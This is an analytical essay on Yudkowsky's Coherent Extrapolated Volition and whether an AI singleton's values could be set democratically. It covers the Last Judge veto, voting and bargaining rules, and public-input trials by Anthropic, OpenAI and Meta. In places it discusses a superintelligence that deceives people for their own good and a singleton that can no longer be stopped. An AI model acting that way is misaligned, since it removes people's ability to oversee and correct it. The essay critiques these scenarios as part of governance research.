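Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement opposes them. This differs from majority rule because, he says, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but if strength and clarity together gave each member of the majority a weight of 0.1 and each member of the minority a weight of 0.9, the majority would score 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the minority 10 × 0.9 = 9.

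Stopping something takes less agreement than steering toward something. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. A decision also needs more agreement the more of the future it rules out. In the space vote, fairly little agreement would be enough to block one specific disaster, such as a weapon that destroys inhabited star systems. Dividing the galaxy into equal shares would take much more, because it directs everyone into one narrow arrangement.

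If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine must not guess. It should stop working on the problem and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, it should keep the options open until humanity makes them.

### A starting procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer. He did not intend it as a permanent government. People might prefer a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right the first time, provided their procedure could detect its own faults.

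This is why he starts from humanity's collective wishes instead of having the machine give each person what that person would want. Individual wishes can't change the rules for how people affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Only a collective procedure could switch to the other approach, by deciding to leave everyone alone.

Someone must also decide who counts as an individual. A six-month-old doesn't wish to become an ordinary adult, so a machine that followed the infant's own volition might turn it into a strange super-infant. A collective procedure would let the rest of humanity object.

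Yudkowsky wrote that parts of the essay were out of date within two days. He had confused the starting procedure with a pleasant society to live in afterward. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence, including those that let a strong minority counter a weak majority and make stopping easier than steering, belonged mainly to that later society. If the starting procedure required compromise, people might have to compromise even on whether to abolish compromise. He wanted a win strong enough to rewrite the procedure completely.

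This change makes founding mistakes easier to correct but leaves minorities less secure. People who cite the 60% and 10% example as a protection for minorities rely on a rule that its inventor has already moved out of the core of his proposal.

### The Last Judge

The machine might work as its designers intended and still produce something terrible. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure one would be necessary, and he thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

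A judge could mistake moral progress for corruption, and an earlier version of an AGI could make the same mistake when asked to check a later one. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad slavery was gone but still vetoed that future out of disgust at interracial marriage.

Yudkowsky therefore allows the programmers or the judge to stop the machine but not to adjust it. If they rejected the result, they could try a different starting procedure, but he would allow only about three attempts, because someone who could reject sixteen outcomes and keep the seventeenth would in effect be choosing the future.

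A Last Judge would give one living person more actual power than the rest of humanity, who would have influence only through predictions about them. Founders could instead give the veto to the public in a referendum, which would be more democratic but would make the problem of 1800 worse if most voters were less broad-minded than the judge.

### Why Yudkowsky thought this was fair

Several of Yudkowsky's reasons for CEV are democratic. He writes that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. In his view, if they wrote their own moral principles into the machine, they would be taking over the world, however good the principles were. He applies this argument even to a bill of rights, and expects he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten.

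He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the starting point. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are cautious enough to build a safe superintelligence and who wonder what advice they would give an atheist American programmer. They can't expect him to follow the Quran, so the best they can do is tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world in his extrapolation. The programmer would give them the same advice. Each side accepts a procedure that doesn't decide in advance whose values win, partly because each expects better-informed people to come to share its view.

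That agreement might break down once people see the result. Those who accepted CEV because they expected it to vindicate their religion would have a new reason to fight if it didn't, although by then the machine might be too powerful to resist.

His most directly democratic reason is that humanity should stay in charge of its own destiny. People's current decisions carry some weight in their volition, but a prediction that they would later be horrified may outweigh those decisions. As people become wiser, their decisions and volitions should come closer together, until their direct votes could determine what the machine does.

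But the machine decides when people have grown up enough, and until then a vote prevails only if it fits the machine's prediction well enough. The machine is supposed to leave open the questions on which it cannot predict what people would want. Voters would have more real power over those questions, so how much CEV leaves to democracy depends on how predictable people are.

### What the later version changed

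A later entry on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, is more cautious about when to use CEV. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends that a project's first advanced AI do some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and suggests that CEV might be an acceptable goal for the second.

The entry's summary also gives slightly different conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The summary has no equivalent of the original condition that people had grown up farther together, which was the most social one.

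According to Arbital, the machine would extrapolate the volitions of every living person, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI, but not those of animals or the dead. If people would want to protect animals after reflection, their extrapolated volitions would already include that wish. Arbital also argues that animals and the dead can't withdraw their political support, a reason based more on power than on fairness. The same reason would exclude future generations, who have the most at stake in the space vote.

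One commenter rejected the claim that equal weight for everyone alive is the obvious fair choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count people not yet born. If the aim is to prevent conflict, equal weights might be a mistake, because they would take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to stop the project.

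The biggest change addresses the possibility that most people are selfish. In 2004, Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and thought that only a Last Judge could prevent it without taking over the world. Arbital suggests a further check. The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition, then separately extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. The second extrapolation could be used to accept or reject the result of the first, but not to edit it.

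If the result was rejected, the machine would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' volition would then judge the new result, and the machine would shut down if that result failed too.

This would protect against a cruel majority, but it fits badly with the principle that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The 2004 essay already let the programmers switch the machine off. The later version gives the project's backers a weighted veto and a second attempt with a different electorate. Some people could lose influence over the future because of a machine's prediction about how they would use power they never had.

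### A predicted choice and an actual one

Suppose 55% of people vote for equal shares, but the machine sets up the reserve because it predicts that humanity would want it on reflection. The machine counted everyone's volition and may have read it correctly. Still, nobody consented to the reserve, since a prediction that someone would agree is not agreement. Nobody argued for it except in the machine's model of them. If the supporters of equal shares had lost a vote instead, they could at least have checked the count and campaigned for another vote.

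In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity has written an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They accept that an unjust society would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but they think its citizens would lose joint authorship of their laws. Authorship requires that people's choices help cause the laws, not just that the laws match what people want. Choosing a spouse differs in the same way from winning a suitable one in a lottery.

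CEV does better on this test than the deity's algorithm, which needs only information about social conditions. CEV depends on what is in people's minds, so different people would get a different result, but that result doesn't come from anything they decide to do together. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to know his personal choices had played a role, because it would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed that CEV could work without it. For Lovett and Zuehl, participation is part of what makes self-government valuable, so even people who choose not to take part in politics miss out.

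In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a much less powerful technology, language models that predict citizens' preferences and vote on their behalf. They judge such proposals by six democratic values. Three matter in themselves: people's equal standing, their authorization of those who hold power, and their participation in political life. The other three matter for their effects: losers accept defeat, people change their views by dealing with opponents, and the public pools its knowledge.

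Even an accurate stand-in would fall short on several of these. Citizens don't develop civic virtue by handing politics to software. People who lose a majority vote can see how it was decided, but they can't inspect how a language model reached its answer. A model trained on someone's existing opinions gives that person no chance to change them by meeting people who disagree. Lazar and Manuali conclude that nobody should automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, at least in societies with unequal power and deep disagreement.

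The machine would predict what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", including how they would influence one another. This partly answers the point about changing one's mind. But simulating a conversation between two neighbors can't reconcile them in real life.

Equality is also hard to achieve because some people may be easier to predict than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that language models predicted political preferences more accurately for people who described themselves as younger, liberal or more educated. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI stand-ins for absent voters and finds that inaccurate estimates of those voters' choices can make majority results much less reliable. A superintelligence should predict far better than these models, but if it were still less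 accurate for some people than for others, people would not have an equal say even if their predicted preferences were weighted equally.

In *The case for modelled democracy* (2022), the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij makes the best case for counting predicted preferences. He would replace the ballot with an interview that records people's political preferences and circumstances and tests their political knowledge. A statistical model would then estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike, and predict what each person would prefer if they had a perfect score on the test. Adding up these predictions would decide the election.

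He tried this on a 2017 British survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Support for remaining in the European Union rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. Two other versions of the model, which held different characteristics fixed, gave 55.7% and 51.9%. Remain won in all three versions, but the size of the shift depended on which characteristics the modeler treated as part of a person's identity and which as a result of ignorance.

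Ahlstrom-Vij argues that these predictions reveal what people really prefer. Suppose someone votes to cut immigration because they think it will help the economy, then learns that it hurts the economy. They will regret their own vote more than a stranger's identical vote, and he thinks this is because they acted against what they already wanted. He also thinks that correcting the vote isn't paternalistic, since voting affects everyone and deserves less protection than a choice about one's own life.

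The argument from regret supports Yudkowsky's distinction between a decision and a volition. It doesn't show that someone else may replace the decision, because a person can regret a vote and still object to anyone changing it. To conclude otherwise would again be to infer a right to rule from knowing best. The argument also covers much less than CEV does. Ahlstrom-Vij changes what people know but holds fixed much of what makes them who they are, including their party and religion. The machine in CEV might also change their character and decades of their relationships.

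CEV is therefore not a democracy while it relies on predictions, even though it takes everyone's values into account. Actual voters could give it a democratic origin by choosing to start it, and they would keep some control if they could stop it later. Yudkowsky's plan doesn't require a vote to start it or a way for voters to stop it. The programmers or the Last Judge decides whether to go ahead, and at some point the machine starts running and can no longer be stopped.

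### Hughes and false consciousness

The sociologist James Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, objects that CEV repeats the Marxist doctrine of false consciousness, which holds that the masses do not know their true interests. Leninists used this doctrine to justify rule by a party that claimed to know those interests better. Hughes belongs to the transhumanist movement, which wants to enhance people through technology, and he presents CEV as a sign that some of its members have abandoned democracy for a new enlightened despotism.

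Hughes's main evidence is Yudkowsky's answer to what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. Hughes quotes him as calling it silly, dangerous and harmful to argue with your own extrapolated volition. The quotation is accurate but stops mid-sentence. In the omitted words, Yudkowsky accuses the objector of "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer", which helps Hughes's case.

The next paragraph of Yudkowsky's essay, which Hughes leaves out, weakens Hughes's reading. Yudkowsky writes that "a CEV has no moral authority" and that he would not have the slightest obligation to change his opinions to match it. The extrapolation might be wrong, he says, or his own volition might differ from humanity's, and he needs to make his own decisions so that he can someday "grow up and vote". Hughes also presents the question as one that Yudkowsky asks at the end of the essay, but it is the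 sixth of ten questions, and a reader, Philip Sutton, asked it.

The proposal also differs from Leninism. A Leninist party's leaders decide what the workers' interests are, while the machine is supposed to derive its answer from everyone's minds, including those of its critics. It would not try to educate anyone. Yudkowsky thinks people should invent their own philosophies, and that a CEV would harm them by arguing with them or even by showing its reasoning. If people would not want extrapolated wishes to govern them, the machine is supposed to replace itself or shut down. Both actual and predicted protests would count.

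These replies answer the charge that CEV dictates what people must believe, but not the charge that it takes away their political power. Someone who supports equal shares may keep believing in them for life while the machine enforces the reserve. The machine would have effective control without claiming moral authority. Because it would not explain itself, people could not tell whether it had read them correctly or overruled them. On Rawls's view, its power would be legitimate only if they could assess its reasons.

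A machine that followed CEV might also deceive people for their own good if it concluded that humanity would approve on reflection. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* raises this possibility and proposes an honesty requirement that no extrapolation could override. Yudkowsky's worry about writing rights into the machine also applies to this requirement. But people can't find out whether a machine is following their volition unless they can rely on it to tell the truth, so the case for building in honesty from the start is stronger than for most rules.

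### If the wishes do not agree

Everything so far assumes that extrapolation produces enough agreement to act on. One of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect this was that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or careless thinking, which extrapolation would remove. He also suggested that hatreds would cancel out, because two hostile peoples want opposite things, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would reinforce each other.

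The analogy works less well when people care about different things without hating anyone. One person may support equal shares out of love for the living, while another supports the reserve out of love for future generations. More knowledge would not necessarily make them agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

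Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. The machine could try extrapolating somewhat further, or applying its steps in a different order, but it must not force an agreement that isn't there. If these attempts failed, it should stop. Arbital is more optimistic, and suggests that complete failure would probably mean the programmers had defined volition badly. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a machine, for example, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent such deaths and not intervene over toppings.

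For disagreements that matter more, the entry borrows Bostrom's proposal for weighing rival moral theories. Each person would have a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegate could use most of their influence on the issues that person cared about most. A few people who cared intensely about animals could then protect animals even if the majority cared little either way.

Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a serious flaw in this. Delegates bargain as though a randomly chosen delegate will get their way if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the other 99% refuse to bargain, their expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the fanatics the entire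 future in return for not creating hell.

In a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random draw as a starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to carry out CEV.

Without the random draw, a narrow but solid majority could do anything it liked to everyone else. Cederborg suggests that the machine should ignore any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This would keep the fanatics from using the machine to harm others. But a wish to stop Steve from enslaving people is also a preference about Steve, and the machine might have to ignore it if he didn't approve. The founders would have to decide which preferences are really about someone else,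 and that decision would write a right into the machine in advance, which Yudkowsky had tried to avoid.

The machine also can't always stay neutral by leaving a disagreement alone. Individuals can each decide some matters for themselves, such as pizza toppings, but humanity can't both divide the stars among the living and leave them untouched for ten thousand years. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were split on this and the machine did nothing, whoever launched ships first would decide. To prevent that, the machine would need a rule for choosing between values that still conflict after all the reflection it can predict.

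## Rules for combining conflicting values, and trials with the public

Suppose a hundred people have learned all they can about the two plans for space and still disagree. Sixty prefer equal shares, and each would gain 1 unit of satisfaction from getting them instead of the reserve. The other forty prefer the reserve, and each would gain 3 units from getting it instead of equal shares. A singleton might learn this from ballots or, as in CEV, from predictions, but either way it needs a rule for combining these preferences into one policy.

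### One disagreement under several rules

Under majority rule, equal shares wins by 60 votes to 40. The rule needs only a count of votes, and with two options nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. But it doesn't measure how much the forty would lose. A rule that adds up the strength of everyone's preferences picks the reserve, because the forty's preferences total 40 × 3 = 120 and the sixty's total 60 × 1 = 60.

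Adding up strengths works only if people report them honestly. If the sixty each claim a strength of 3 units, equal shares wins by 180 to 120. The forty can then claim 10, and the sixty can do the same. If 10 is the maximum, everyone who wants to win claims 10, and equal shares wins by 600 to 400. The rule then works like majority rule, except that anyone who told the truth has lost most of their influence. There is also no agreed way to check that one person's 3 means as much as another's.

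Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits to spend across many issues, and casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so each extra vote takes more credits than the last. People add votes until another isn't worth the credits to them, so someone who cares three times as much casts about three times as many. If the sixty cast one vote each and the forty cast three each, the reserve wins by 120 to 60. To reverse that, the sixty would have to spend more than four times as many credits, leaving them fewer for issues they care about more.

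If the space vote is the only issue, though, everyone spends all their credits because they have no other use for them. With 9 credits each, all hundred people cast three votes, and equal shares wins 180 to 120. Quadratic voting also favors groups that divide their votes among more people. One person needs 81 credits to cast nine votes, but nine people casting one vote each need only 9 in total, so anyone who could enroll friends, or copies of an AI, could get the same number of votes with far fewer credits.

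In the moral parliament that Arbital borrowed from Bostrom, delegates bargain over many issues at once. Suppose they must also decide how to manage Earth's oceans. Each of the sixty prefers one policy by 3 units, and each of the forty prefers another by 1. The sixty can outvote the forty on both issues and gain 4 units each, so they have no reason to accept a deal in which the forty get the reserve, the sixty get their ocean policy, and everyone gains 3.

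The minority therefore needs some bargaining power. If a randomly chosen delegate decides everything when talks fail, each of the sixty can expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and each of the forty 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so both sides now prefer the deal. But the same random draw would let a few fanatics extort the whole future from everyone else, which is why Yudkowsky gave it up.

The singleton could also divide the stars, handing out 60% in equal shares and keeping 40% in reserve. If people's satisfaction is proportional to the number of stars their plan covers, the sixty get 36 units and the forty get 48. The total, 84, is higher than under majority rule but lower than if the forty got everything they wanted.

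Division beats both when each side can get most of what it wants from part of the stars. If each side gets a fraction s of its full satisfaction, the total is 180s, which is more than 120 when s is above two-thirds. That is plausible here because the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so 60% of them would still give every living person about seven. Division by headcount also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. However, it doesn't satisfy people who care about what happens everywhere, such as someone who thinks slavery is wrong and will not be content with a galaxy that allows it in only 40% of star systems.

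Finally, people could trade. Suppose the sixty have won a majority vote and the forty offer to buy them out. If each of the forty pays the equivalent of 2.25 units, each of the sixty receives 1.5 for giving up something worth 1, and everyone is better off. Offers of payment are also more believable than claims about feelings. But the forty can't pay if they are poor, and the future generations who would benefit from the reserve can't pay at all. Each of the forty would also prefer the others to pay.

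| Rule | Gain to the sixty | Gain to the forty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Adding up honest strengths | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Division, satisfaction proportional to stars | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Division, each side 80% satisfied | 48 | 96 | 144 |
| Majority rule followed by trade | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The totals depend on the assumption that a unit means the same for everyone. Even without that assumption, division and trade leave both sides with something, while the other two rules leave one side with nothing.

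### What Arrow's theorem rules out

With more than two options, even counting votes becomes difficult, because the majority's preferences can go around in a circle. Suppose someone proposes auctioning the stars, and the voters form three blocs of equal size. The first bloc prefers equal shares, then the reserve, then the auction. The second prefers the reserve, then the auction, then equal shares. The third prefers the auction, then equal shares, then the reserve. Two-thirds of voters then prefer equal shares to the reserve, two-thirds prefer the reserve to the auction, and two-thirds prefer the auction to equal shares.

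A singleton that set the order of the votes could choose which of the three options won, even if every vote were honest. If it held a vote between equal shares and the reserve, then put the winner against the auction, the auction would win. If it started with the reserve against the auction, then put the winner against equal shares, equal shares would win.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever method of combining rankings can avoid trouble of this kind altogether. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

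- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority rule meets all the conditions of Arrow's theorem when there are only two options. Rules that use the strength of preferences fall outside the theorem, which covers only rankings, but they bring back the problems of exaggeration and of comparing one person's units with another's. The theorem doesn't show that collective choice is impossible or that every rule is equally bad. A singleton's founders must decide which condition to give up, and whoever controls the list of options and the order of voting may have more power than the voters.

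### The case for deep democracy

Most people have no chance of installing their own values in an AGI, and some who could would think it wrong to try. Tyler John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, suggests that both groups should aim for a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning that the outcome should respond to everything each person cares about and how much they care. Elections today fall far short of this because voters can only choose between candidates.

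Part of its appeal is that it protects against dictators and majorities. Like CEV, it also removes a reason to race, because nobody would gain by finishing first. John also thinks AI will make the process more practical by helping people explore their own values and find compromises.

The argument is especially strong for people with unusual values. Suppose someone believes that arranging matter in one particular way, perhaps to produce as much pleasure as possible, is 10<sup>20</sup> times more valuable than anything else people would do with it. If the majority disagrees and uses no matter that way, this person will think the future has lost practically all its value. If one person in a thousand holds this view and together they get a thousandth of the resources, they achieve a thousandth of what they consider the best possible future, which is vastly better than nothing. People with many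 different views could all do well from such a division.

John leaves the mechanism open. It could be a vote, a negotiation between AGIs representing different people, or a market in which everyone has similar wealth and power. He even allows for a lottery that picks a dictator, because everyone would have an equal chance beforehand. This idea can therefore permit systems far from democracy as most people understand it, because only the winner would have any control after the draw.

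### Objections to it

Readers on the EA Forum complained that the proposal for deep democracy was underspecified. If deep democracy means responding well to everyone's values, it is good by definition, and the hard trade-offs appear only when someone describes an actual system.

In reply, he named Nash bargaining as a rule he liked. It starts from a default, the outcome if there is no deal, and considers only options that leave everyone at least as well off. It then picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains. Since one gain of zero makes the whole product zero, the rule avoids leaving anyone with no gain. It also doesn't require comparable units. If someone doubles all their numbers, every product doubles and the same option wins, so inflating numbers this way doesn't help them.

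But the result depends heavily on the default. One reader, who had tried Nash bargaining in a model of a moral parliament, gave an example with two outlooks. The first is concerned with suffering everywhere, and the second only with what happens nearby. If the default is the world's current course, plan P gives them gains of 2 and 10, while plan Q gives 4 and 6. Q wins, because 4 × 6 = 24 and 2 × 10 = 20. If the default is instead the worst possible future, and that future is 10,000 units worse than the current course for the first outlook but only 2 units worse for the second, P wins by about 120,000 to 80,000, although nobody's preferences have changed.

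In the space vote, the choice of default could decide the outcome. If nobody may use the stars until there is a deal, supporters of the reserve already have what they want and can refuse every offer, but they have good reason to bargain if whoever arrives first keeps the stars. He admitted that he had not thought much about defaults, and expected that some person or some requirement would have to give way. A singleton's founders could therefore decide much of the outcome just by choosing the default.

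Another objection was that trade already combines people's preferences in fine detail, as deep democracy is supposed to do, and that voting is necessary mainly where trade works badly. If some people are too poor for their values to count, governments could redistribute wealth. He largely agreed, and said that on some days he thinks of deep democracy as a decentralized market with a lot of redistribution. This arrangement is attractive, but under a singleton it would last only while the ruler respected property and kept redistributing.

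The same critic doubted that holding votes would make a hegemon acceptable. If it is illegitimate and coercive for one company's leaders to impose their values on the world through AI, imposing a voting system may also be illegitimate. It would be better for them to give up power, or never to become a hegemon. Independent states usually compromise without a world ruler because war is so destructive.

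This is a strong argument against founding a singleton in order to make the world democratic. It is less useful to people who already live under a singleton. They can ask it to give up some of its powers, but they will still want it to use any it keeps in ways that respond to everyone's values. A modified version of the critic's point still holds, because a ruler that asks people what they value and acts on the answer still decides whether to ask again.

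Utilitarians should worry most about the objection that compromise may forfeit nearly everything they value. Under a proportional division, supporters of a view held by one person in a thousand would get a thousandth of the resources. If value is proportional to resources, a 1% chance of seizing everything would be worth ten times as much to them on average. Nash bargaining can also give up a large total to avoid a very unequal result. Under this rule, an option that gives two groups 2 units each would rank above one that gives them 100 and 0.03, because 2 × 2 is more than 100 × 0.03.

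He conceded that the gamble could make sense for someone who already had a lot of power, but he objected that racing is wasteful and that others might exclude the gamblers as punishment. Both considerations apply mainly before a singleton forms. Afterwards, a small group has no realistic chance of seizing everything, so a guaranteed thousandth looks much better to them. The founders, who would have to set up deep democracy, are also the people most tempted to gamble.

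The proposal leaves open who gets a say. If every creature that can suffer gets one, insects could easily outweigh humans. He accepted that no neutral answer exists, and suggested that people could argue about the initial electorate and then use their votes to include animals or others they care about.

### Majorities that want everyone to be the same

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley distinguishes two ideals that people call democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how others govern them, without letting any group force its way of life on the rest. Homogenizing democracy means finding the values that the good majority supposedly shares and organizing society around them.

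He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on every building, and most believe that the mosque would lead people to hell, they will probably reject it. Weighing the strength of preferences might not save the mosque, because people who believe that souls are at stake care a great deal. Even if each Muslim cares by 10 units and each Catholic by only 2, the Catholics win by 160 to 100 in a town of a hundred. The mosque is safe only if the town has taken the decision away from the majority, for example by letting landowners build places of worship without a vote.

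Masley applies this to chatbots. He thinks models would become much more conservative, and less sure about evolution, if the public voted on their values. He would rather have different communities build their own models, and says he has no interest in what the Taliban think a private company's chatbot should value. But he says the Taliban's opinions would become relevant if AI determined basically everything that happens on Earth.

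A singleton would be that exception, because people could not switch to another world order the way they can switch to another chatbot. This makes it more important for everyone to have a say in a singleton's values, and more dangerous to let a majority decide them alone. Dividing territory or resources among different ways of life would preserve some of the variety that separate models provide, as long as the singleton enforced the boundaries against majorities as well as invaders.

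### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have tried several ways of involving the public in decisions about a model's values. The best documented is an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier pilots without this filter had produced poor data. On Polis, an online platform for finding agreement, participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed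 duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

The researchers selected statements based on support across groups, not overall popularity alone. Software sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, and each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group contains 65% of participants. A statement supported by 90% of that group and 50% of the smaller one has 76% support overall and a score of 0.45. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49.

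The final cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in each group. The researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The models did equally well at mathematics and language tasks, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. There was no measurable difference in how far the two models leaned toward liberals or conservatives.

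So public input doesn't have to make a model more bigoted, as Masley fears it would, but this is only weak evidence about what a straight majority vote would do, because the scoring method removed most of the statements that divided people. The researchers also didn't settle the hardest part of combining values, which is deciding what to do when principles conflict. They included each principle separately and left that decision to the model.

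*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose would govern. The scoring method partly answers this, because a group that strongly disagrees can keep a principle out. But the software found only two groups, so a view held by one person in a hundred would have had almost no effect. Even the smaller of the two groups could only block principles, whereas deep democracy would require that it could also add its own distinctive values to the constitution.

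The result didn't bind Anthropic, which used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment and incorporates none of its lessons. He credits the company for explaining its reasoning in public, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

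### Trials at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked the public about its existing rules instead of inviting them to write new ones. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests where people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

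OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec. The participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The ranking model's training had included human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

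Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers were reasonably concerned that participants had judged single conversations without considering what might happen if millions of people could use the same permission for political manipulation. But nobody went back to ask the participants whether they agreed with the amendments or accepted the reasons for the rejections.

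A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined why people preferred one response to another. It used criteria that participants in the original study had rated from −10 to 10, including many they had written themselves. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Some of the criteria conflicted. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted the model to avoid religious commentary and another wanted it to explain the Islamic context.

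The researchers published the full set of criteria and a shorter set with up to four popular, compatible ones for each request. They tested both on 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its comparisons.

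Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter set often reflects the dominant views among the participants. It is coherent partly because it drops what the minority wanted. That is convenient for training a model, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement. The full set keeps the minority's views, but no single response could satisfy everything in it. OpenAI didn't promise to follow either set, and the researchers say the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's.

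Meta has used Deliberative Polling, which gives people more time to think. Organizers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Meta's second Community Forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It compared their views on the principles that should guide chatbots before and after they deliberated. Meta uses the results to inform its policies and products, but doesn't have to follow them.

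The lab later extended the method to several companies at once. In November 2025, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as participating companies. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions, but became more open to this with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab presents these views as guidance for the companies and does not announce any commitment to adopt them. It planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

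### Grading the trials

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a six-level scale for judging how much power an organization has handed over. They modeled it on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, where control also moves in stages, from driver to car. The space vote illustrates the levels.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
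| L0 | Nothing | The singleton picks a plan alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | It asks for opinions, then does what it thinks best |
| L2 | Writes a full decision that applies unless the authority amends or vetoes it by preset rules | The public drafts a plan, which the singleton can veto on grounds it announced in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The singleton must carry out the public's plan |
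| L4 | Starts automatically under preset conditions and binds the authority | Every proposal to open a new region of space triggers a binding vote |
| L5 | Also governs when and how to use democratic processes, within a system of checks and balances | The public can change what triggers a vote and who runs it |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's Community Forums at L1. By the same definitions, OpenAI's collective alignment work and the Stanford forum on agents are at L1, because the companies remained free to decide what to do with the results. Anthropic could have reached L2 by setting its rules for editing and rejecting principles beforehand, or L3 by promising to adopt the outcome.

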